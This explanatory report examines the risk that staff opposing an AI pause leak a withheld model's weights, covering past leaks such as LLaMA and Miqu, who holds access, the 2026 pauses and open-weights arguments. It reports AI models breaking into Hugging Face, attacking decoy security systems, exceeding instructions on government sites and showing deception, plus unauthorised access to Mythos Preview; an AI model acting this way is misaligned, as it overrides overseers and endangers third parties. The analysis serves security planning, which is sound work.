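# Staff who oppose an AI pause and might leak a withheld model: motives, past leaks and prevention

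## What it means to withhold a model, and who could leak it

A withheld model is one that an AI company has finished training but has decided not to release, or to give only to selected users. Companies usually withhold a model when their tests suggest that it could help people do serious harm, or that it behaves in ways they cannot yet control. A company can also pause, which means halting the training, development or release of a model or class of models for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both did so in 2026.

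After either step, the model still exists as files on the company's computers, and some people need access to those files to do their work. Anyone with authorised access is an insider, including employees, contractors, and the staff of cloud companies and partners. An insider who thinks the pause is a mistake could single-handedly end it by publishing the files. There is no known case of laboratory staff doing this in protest at a pause, so much of the evidence about the risk comes from related cases.

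### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model produces text by doing a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the output improves. When training ends, the company saves the weights to disk, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without the company's help or knowledge.

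A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so this is only a rough guide. Running such a model takes a server with several specialised chips, and cloud companies rent out these servers by the hour.

Most leading developers sell access to their best models but keep the weights. The customer's software sends a request to the company's servers through an API (application programming interface) and gets an answer back. The company can cut off access at any time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on June 12 to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable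 both models for every customer.

A developer cannot switch off published weights, because people download them and pass on copies. It can ask websites to take the files down, but it cannot find every copy, and it receives no data from those on private computers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as the reason for delaying a planned open-weight model (one that anybody may download) in summer 2025. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A company can still release a withheld model later, but it cannot withdraw one that has leaked.

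A leaked copy also lacks many of the commercial product's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block requests such as those for malware. A person who takes only the weights does not get the classifiers.

OpenAI's tests give some idea of the difference safeguards make. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment that used decoy targets to measure whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off. OpenAI believes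 that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, but somebody running leaked weights would be running the model without them.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the weights themselves provide some protection. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around those refusals in cybersecurity, Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. But someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, with no time limit and no risk of losing an account.

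### Leaks, theft, misuse and disclosure

News reports use "leak" for several different events, only one of which gives the public a withheld model.

A leak of weights is an unauthorised public release by someone who had access to them. It makes the model permanently available to everyone, which undoes the decision to withhold it.

Theft means taking weights without authorisation for a particular recipient, such as a rival company or a state. The recipient has good reason to keep quiet, so the pause may look intact from outside. Theft suits someone who wants money or works for a foreign government, but it does little for someone who believes the public ought to have the model.

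Unauthorised use means running the model on its owner's servers without permission, perhaps with a borrowed key or by continuing an experiment after managers have ordered it to stop. The weights stay on those servers, and the owner can end the use by closing the account, though this does not undo any harm already done with the model.

Disclosing information about the model is different again, because nobody can run a model from a description of it. An employee might tell a journalist or a regulator that the model exists, what it did in tests, or why managers stopped work on it. This can embarrass the company, and technical details might help a competitor. When the information concerns danger or wrongdoing and goes to someone able to act on it, the disclosure is whistleblowing.

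A company that counts all of these together will misjudge its risk. Repeated press stories about a withheld model mean that some of its staff talk to reporters, but they are weak evidence that any of those staff would publish the weights.

### Who holds access

Companies publish little about who can access their model weights. The table shows the usual arrangement at a large developer, but individual companies may differ.

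| Group | What they can typically reach | Could they copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Training runs, test results and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Often, where they can read the stored files directly and not only run the model |
| Infrastructure staff | Storage, computing clusters and networks | Usually; they tend to have the broadest technical access |
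| Security staff | Permissions, logs and alerts | Sometimes; they also know what the monitoring covers |
| Contractors | Anything from rating a model's answers to administering its servers | Seldom for those who rate answers, often for administrators |
| Cloud providers' staff | The physical machines and the software beneath the developer's own | In principle, unless encryption or special hardware prevents it |
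| Partner organisations | The model through an API; a few partners host it on their own servers | Only where the partner hosts the weights |
| Government testers | The model through an API, sometimes with safeguards reduced | Rarely |

The number of people who can use a model is therefore a poor guide to the number who could leak it. A post on an online forum, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, contains Anthropic's announcement that its launch partners and over 40 further organisations could use Mythos Preview, a withheld model, to look for security flaws. The announcement does not suggest that any of them received the weights. Anthropic also asks outside evaluators who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to work, by default, in a sealed environment that connects only to the model's API. An evaluator who disagreed with a pause could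 misuse the model or talk about it, but would not have the weights to publish.

The risk of a leak comes mainly from people inside the developer and those who run its servers. In spring 2026 Anthropic cut the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is lasting permission, as opposed to permission for a single task. Anthropic did not say how many accounts had this access before or after the cut. Automated accounts matter because software uses them to move and run models, and a person who controls the software may be able to use its permissions.

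### The pauses of 2026

Most of the year's pauses followed incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and no insider caused these incidents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three cases during outside testing, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on August 4.

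OpenAI stopped first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could restart. OpenAI gave no start date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, places the halt in July, but *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) places it in August.

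A separate worry about Astra, then unreleased, prolonged the disruption. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's internal safety policy, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included stronger protection and encryption of the weights. Work that met the rules continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments ahead of the rest. On August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

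OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, while smaller runs continued under tighter controls. It was still holding back some small experimental runs on September 1. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on September 3. Fortune (2026) reported that another unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, had also played a key role in the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. Deactivating a model stops people from running it, but the company can still keep the weights.

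Anthropic's pause was also partial. It stopped external cybersecurity testing of unreleased models, and briefly its internal testing, while it added monitoring and stronger isolation. For "several weeks", it also suspended the higher-risk environments (simulated tasks in which models practise) used for reinforcement learning on unreleased models. By August 31, when Anthropic described these measures, both kinds of testing and most of the training had resumed. Some environments were still suspended until they had a manual review or a better classifier, and Anthropic gave no end date for the pause. It had made a quieter halt in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

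In September OpenAI went further and withheld a finished model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Davis (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, writes that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour and a tendency to act without the user's permission. Davis adds that OpenAI planned to use the same base model (the network before the later stages of training that shape its conduct) for further research. If that second-hand account is right, some researchers kept working with at least part of the withheld model.

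OpenAI never announced a reversal. On November 17 it released a later version, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, which fits with 6.1 never having come out. So for roughly two months, OpenAI had a trained model that the public knew about but could not use. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has since deleted the weights.

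OpenAI began its second training pause on September 25, within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future, as Condon reported. This pause seems to have affected staff more than the summer one, because it extended to their own use of the models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with frontier training now cut off from the internet. OpenAI published its account of the new arrangements, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23.

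### How little the record shows

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science of AI risk backed by many governments, identifies no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their 2026 incidents do not describe one either. Restricted weights have reached the public without a confirmed theft, as Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu did. Thefts may also have happened without being publicly confirmed. A company may not notice that its weights were copied, or may notice and say nothing, and a state that obtained a copy would not advertise it.

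The 2026 pauses are also weak evidence of how insiders would behave under a longer one. They were partial, and the halts in training mostly lasted a few weeks. An engineer who thought one of them foolish could wait for it to end, and in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra a replacement arrived before the winter. No company has yet tried a halt of a year or more with no successor in sight, which would put far more strain on the people who disagreed with it.

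## What past leaks of restricted weights show

The best-documented leaks of restricted weights started outside the company that trained the model. Meta gave its LLaMA models to approved researchers in 2023, Mistral gave an early model to a few customers, and in both cases someone then posted the files publicly. Neither company had paused anything, so these are only related cases, but they are the best evidence available on how fast leaked weights spread and how little their owner can do about it.

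### LLaMA: one week from announcement to leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The models were strong for their time. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a set of tests. Meta limited access to the weights to researchers at universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, who had to apply and were approved case by case, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. Successful applicants accepted a noncommercial licence and received a link to download the files. After that, Meta relied largely on them to follow the licence.

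A week later the weights were on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Verge Today dates the post to Friday, March 3, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) says a user called "llamanon" posted the files the day before. The post linked to a torrent, a way of sharing large files in which everyone who downloads also passes pieces on to others, so there is no central server for an owner to shut down.

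Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, described what happened next in an interview with The Verge on March 6 and published the transcript. Presser began downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the leaker's own download link from Meta, apparently left in by accident. The link still worked, and the models downloaded from it at 220 megabytes per second.

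Presser told other people about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then spent about 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that does not charge for downloads, and pointed his download script at the new copy. He assumes thousands of people used it.

Two hours is a quick reaction from a large company, but it was too slow to prevent copying. The four models have 118 billion weights in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes each. At 220 megabytes per second, they take about 18 minutes to download, and a terabyte would take about 75 minutes.

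The leaker's identity is not publicly established. Presser did not think it was a Meta employee, because the link looked like the ones Meta sent to outside applicants. He also thought Meta could easily find the person by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of links sent, but Meta has not publicly named anyone.

There is even less evidence about motive. Tech Newsday reported that Llamanon posted in a thread for people who play with AI chatbots. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also asked Meta, on the company's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add the torrent link there. The request could have come from a hobbyist who believed the model should be free, or it could have been a joke at Meta's expense, and the person who made it may not have been the leaker.

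### How Meta responded, and what followed

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, it acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also started asking websites to remove copies of the weights on copyright grounds. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, passed on one such request and warned users not to upload the weights.

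The largest known takedown came 17 days after the torrent. Meta (2023), acting through a contractor, asked GitHub to remove Presser's download script. Other users had copied the script's repository (project folder) so many times that GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories. The takedown made the weights harder to find for people who did not know where to look, but it could not affect the torrent or the copies on private computers.

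In June, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, still described the model as available to anyone in the world. Their letter to Meta, in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), called the leak regrettable but predictable and the protections against it "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what technical safeguards it had used to stop them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own servers instead of the files. Anyone who plans to give restricted weights to outsiders should be able to answer those questions beforehand.

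The senators could cite only modest harms. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot built from it went offline soon after its release because it gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators feared fraud and malware, but wrote that the full scope of abuse was not yet known.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, made a different criticism. He told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious person who went looking for it. A withheld model would be in the same position after a leak, since law-abiding researchers would hesitate to use it and criminals would not. The company would then probably come under pressure to release the model officially, which is what a leaker who opposed the pause would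 want.

Fortune (2024) reported that after Meta's first Llama model leaked, it caught on with developers, who liked that it was free and state of the art. Two of Meta's research leaders, Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then argued for a wide open release of its successor, Llama 2, and Meta did publish those weights. The leak may not have changed the decision, because LeCun and Pineau also expected an open release to improve the model faster and at lower cost. But someone now tempted to leak a model could easily see this as a success, because the model became available to anyone, the company moved towards open release, and nobody is publicly known to have faced consequences.

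### Miqu: a leak by a customer's employee

The next well-documented leak was of a model that Mistral, a French AI company, had made by retraining Llama 2 so that it could quickly offer a model to a few early customers. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. People who tried it noticed that it used Mistral's prompt format and did unusually well in tests. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it beat every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark.

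Some users suspected Mistral of leaking the model for publicity, since the company was known for releasing models with no fanfare. Within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly". The copy was quantised, or compressed by storing each weight with fewer digits, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show where a copy came from. Mensch did not explain how Mistral had identified the source.

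Mistral had finished the model's initial training in September 2023, on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B. The leak came about four months later, though it is not known how long the customer had held the files.

The compression did little to limit the leak. Another user soon produced an uncompressed version, which did not restore the lost digits but made the model easier to modify. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, expected people to train improved versions from it. Giving partners only a compressed copy is therefore unlikely to stop outsiders from building on the model if it leaks.

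Mistral made no public attempt to remove the model. Mensch's only known request was a joking comment on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". He also said that Mistral had made good progress since and told people to stay tuned. He could be relaxed because the model was old, a better one was on the way, and the leak was good publicity.

A takedown would probably have failed anyway. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user proposed removing the model out of respect for Mistral. Another promised to upload it again if it was removed, and others said they were putting it on file-sharing networks. One participant claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA. That history is doubtful, but the comment shows that at least some people saw the earlier leak as a precedent to follow.

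### Models that got out shortly before release

Two further leaks concern models that the developer was about to publish anyway, and the evidence for both is thinner.

In June 2023, Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, offered the weights of Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 for research and promised an open release in mid-July. The Decoder reported that researchers had to request access, and the licence forbade them to distribute, publish or host the weights. Somebody posted a copy on Hugging Face with that licence attached. It is unclear who first passed the files on, or when. Stability AI released version 1.0 on July 26, so a leak could have brought public access forward by about a month at most.

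The other case is Llama 3.1 405B, at the time Meta's largest model. *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, from the newsletter GenAI360, reported that the model had allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before its official release on July 23, 2024. If so, the leak gave the public access one day early. There is no good account of who leaked it or how Meta responded, and Meta had little reason to pursue a leak of files it was about to release.

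These two leaks are a poor guide to how many insiders would publish a model withheld as dangerous. Someone who leaks a model that everyone will have next month can see it as impatience, whereas those insiders would be overriding a judgement about safety.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a release by a partner

In October 2022, Runway and Stability AI disagreed over the release of a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, though the release did not clearly break any rules. Runway, a software company, had worked on the model with researchers in Munich, and Stability AI had provided computing power. When Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, Stability AI asked the site to take it down. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI had called the model a leak of its intellectual property.

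Runway's chief executive replied in the same discussion that there had been no breach. He pointed out that the model continued Runway's earlier work, which was already public under an open licence, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

Several people in the discussion believed that Stability AI had been holding version 1.5 back to make it harder to produce sexual images and fake pictures of real people. Some thanked Runway for releasing it uncensored, and others accused Runway of releasing it before it was ready. If that was the reason for the delay, this is the closest of these cases to someone ending a safety delay by publishing the weights. But Runway had helped to make the model and had at least an arguable right to release it, which an employee or contractor would not have. Before a company withholds a model it developed with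 partners, it therefore needs to settle whether each partner has agreed to withhold it too.

Runway itself later took down its Hugging Face page for the model. The model was still available because ZXC172 posted an archival copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, for anyone to download.

### Two incidents in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the only one of these models that its developer was withholding because of what it could do. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, but a handful of people in a private chat on the messaging platform Discord got access on the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the incident, drawing on a Bloomberg report. One member of the chat worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model online by combining that person's access with information about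 Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a company involved in AI training.

The group used Mythos Preview continuously from then on, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". In that statement, Anthropic gave no indication that its own monitoring had caught the group first.

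This was unauthorised use, not a leak as the headline called it. Anthropic could still end the access, and there was no report that the group had taken the weights. If the same contractor had been able to copy the weights, the model would have been impossible to recall, as LLaMA was within hours.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that unauthorised access "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to the model. He was talking about permission to use the model, but his reasoning applies at least as strongly to weights. LLaMA went out to approved researchers, and it took only one of them to publish it.

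Model weights escaped their owners' control in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins. Investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that works for money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the second break-in, the attackers came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They reached data that included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an account of the company's November 9 notice. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights among the affected data.

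Outsiders carried out this theft, and 杨 writes that they wanted credentials for AI services, which they could resell. The incident still matters to a company running a pause, because the attackers reached customers' weights without having to enter those customers' systems. A dissenting employee of a hosting company could exploit the same weakness.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had access, and on what terms | Time until the leak | Who did it, and why | Owner's response | Could the owner withdraw the copies? |
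|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Joint developers; open licence on earlier versions | Unknown | Runway, which said that it had the right to publish | Stability AI asked for removal, then withdrew the request | No; a copy outlived Runway's own page |
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved researchers; noncommercial licence | About a week after the announcement | Probably an approved applicant; motive unknown | Closed the download link; sent takedown requests | No |
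| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, mid-2023 | Researchers on request; licence forbade sharing | At most about a month, if before the open release | Unknown | Released version 1.0 as planned | No sign that it did |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Early customers; exact terms unknown | About four months after initial training | A customer's employee, called "over-enthusiastic" | Confirmed the leak; joked about attribution | It did not try |
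| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (alleged) | Unknown | One day before release | Unknown | Released the model as planned | Pointless after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 (use only) | Selected organisations and contractors; no weights reported taken | Same day as the announcement | A small online group that included a contractor; motive unknown | Investigated | Not needed; it could cut off access |
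| Fireworks AI, October 2026 (theft) | A hosting company held customers' weights | Unknown | Criminals, for money | Called in investigators; told customers | Unknown |

The Mythos Preview and Fireworks rows are there for contrast and should not go into any count of leaks.

### What the cases leave open

None of these cases shows how often laboratory staff would leak a model out of conviction. The LLaMA leaker's motive is unknown. Mensch described someone else's employee as "over-enthusiastic", and he had good reason to play down the leak. The word could mean that the employee believed in open models, wanted to impress strangers online, or was careless about the terms.

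The people in these cases also differed from a developer's own staff. An approved researcher who leaked LLaMA risked trouble over a licence, while an engineer at a leading laboratory would risk a job, shares in the company and possibly prosecution, and would probably be monitored more closely. That should make a leak by staff less likely. But an engineer has seen the model work, may have spent a year building it, and has to live with the pause every day, so may feel much more strongly about it.

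We also can't calculate a leak rate, because Meta has not published the number of people it approved for LLaMA, and nobody has counted the restricted models that developers shared with outsiders without a leak. News reports cover leaks, not customers who keep a model private. OpenAI and Anthropic have held unreleased models for years without a publicly known leak of weights from inside, which is somewhat reassuring, but for most of that time their staff had no long pause to object to.

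The models were also far weaker than anything a company would withhold today. Llama 3.1 405B ranked second of the 67 models then on the scale in Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* when it came out, and it now ranks 169th of 248. LLaMA and Miqu are older and smaller. The limited harm that followed the LLaMA leak is therefore no reason to expect limited harm from a model that can break into well-defended systems.

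For the same reason, the owners' mild responses to these leaks are a poor guide to how a developer would respond if a withheld model leaked. Mistral could joke about the leak of an old model, but a developer that had called its model too dangerous to release could not, and governments would probably get involved within hours.

A modern leak might also spread differently. Presser pointed out that the largest LLaMA model could run on a single specialised chip that rented for about $2 an hour, and this helped hobbyists take it up quickly. A model withheld in 2026 would probably need a whole server, so fewer people would try it out of curiosity in the first week. That would be little protection against a criminal group or a state, which could afford the server and would need only one copy.

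## Why staff might release a model on principle

Nobody knows why the LLaMA leaker acted, but an insider who published a withheld model on principle would probably argue either that powerful AI models should be open to everyone or that pausing is futile because rivals will soon build the same thing. Many thoughtful people believe one or the other, including some who run AI companies. Anyone who runs a pause will hear both arguments from staff and needs good answers to them.

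### The case for open weights

On July 24, 2026, a group of companies published an open letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies by August 2.

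The signatories mainly worry that if a few companies control the most capable models, the world will depend on a small number of "single points of failure" and competition will suffer. Customers of a closed model also depend on its maker for access. When the US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, every customer lost access. A business running downloaded weights on its own servers would have kept working.

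They also argue that releasing weights improves safety. Outsiders cannot fully examine a closed model, so it may fail in ways that only its developer could notice. If the weights are public, thousands of researchers can look for problems and build safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does not sell models, accepts part of this argument. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research, including some of the institute's own, requires access to weights.

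Defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is a strong example for someone who already distrusts closed laboratories.

Finally, the signatories appeal to the history of open-source software, which developers have shared and improved since the 1980s and which most of the internet now depends on. An engineer who learned to program from other people's free code may feel a duty to share in return.

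An insider could think all this applies even more strongly to a withheld model. The company usually keeps the model, may still use it for research, and may let chosen partners use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Withholding a model can therefore leave its power with fewer people than selling it would. The insider might also suspect the company's motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn that safety scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies.

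### The critics' reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter three days later in a published statement. He agreed with much of it. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. But he doubted that wide access to dangerous capabilities would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

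The critic Papadatos made a similar point about hacking, telling The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Nvidia answered in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that misuse is not unique to open systems. That is true, but it does not address the fact that nobody can withdraw published weights. The letter's signatories concede this and add that modified versions are hard to trace.

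The balance probably differs between dangers. A developer can fix a software flaw in days, and a capable model can help find it, so defenders may gain more than attackers if they get the model first. Even then, timing matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

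Both sides want models to be tested. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and the signatories want rigorous evaluation and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company that withholds a model because of bad test results can therefore claim some support from both. A dissenter can fairly reply that test results don't demonstrate much if nobody outside the company has checked them, but the remedy is to let outsiders test the model.

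### Supporting open release is different from supporting a leak

The letter's signatories want governments to let developers publish their own models, but they do not propose that employees publish models against a developer's wishes. Their only comment on taking things from closed models is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They defend it as a normal technique but write that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns".

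Two of the signatories have also tried to limit access to their own models. Meta had sent takedown requests after the LLaMA leak, before it signed the letter. OpenAI signed in July and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Because companies signed the letter, it is not evidence of what any particular employee thinks. If Google or OpenAI treated enthusiasm for open models as a warning sign, it would be suspecting staff for agreeing with the company's public position.

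An insider who believes in open weights would leak a model on principle only if they also believed that this particular model should be public despite its test results, and that they were entitled to make that decision for everyone else. The arguments for open weights provide little support for either belief.

Concentration of power is the strongest argument for leaking, because a leak would end the company's exclusive control of the model. But a leak would also concentrate power, since one person, probably anonymous, would make an irreversible decision for the whole world. That decision is also prone to error, because when many people could each act alone, the person who most overestimates the value of leaking decides for everyone (the unilateralist's curse).

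A leak weakens the safety argument more, because that argument depends on many honest researchers and defenders using the model, and they would be more hesitant than criminals to use leaked weights. Attackers would get the full benefit of the model and defenders only part of it, leaving defenders worse off relative to attackers than after an official release of the same weights.

A lawful release also gives the developer time to prepare. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot offered its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through an API and promised to publish the weights by November 4. Moonshot first measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It did so by cutting hacking data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).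 A person who leaks a withheld model skips this work, and the company may have withheld the model because the work was unfinished.

An insider whose real complaint is secrecy has no need to publish a dangerous model's weights, because they can tell people a great deal about the model without giving them the means to run it.

### The futility argument

An insider can think a pause is futile without caring about open models at all. The argument starts from competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that US laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. Applied to a withheld model, the reasoning runs as follows:

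1. The model is dangerous because of what it can do, so any other model with the same abilities is equally dangerous.
2. Rivals will have a model with those abilities within months, whatever this company does.
3. The pause can therefore delay the danger by only a few months.
4. A delay of a few months makes nobody safer.
5. Meanwhile the company loses its lead, perhaps to a rival that is less careful or answers to an authoritarian government.
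6. The pause therefore does harm and no good, and the company should end it.

This is a serious argument, and somebody who accepts every step has good reason to oppose the pause. But its conclusion is only that the company should resume work. To justify a leak, a person must also believe that an insider should publish the weights if the company refuses.

### How far behind the rivals are

The evidence on how soon rivals will catch up mostly supports the dissenter. The best open-weight models of 2026 have been about two to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the model and the test.

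*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the figure was 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed. Epoch AI, CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and UK AISI have made similar comparisons using their own tests. Barry used Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

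| Source | Open-weight model | Ability compared | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the best since January | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | General | About 8 months |
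| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap is closing. It has narrowed in hacking, where UK AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But on Raschka's measure, it was 71 days when Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, 130 days with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 days with Kimi K3 in July 2026.

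The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model for tests they can see. Comparisons on public tests may therefore make rivals look closer than they are.

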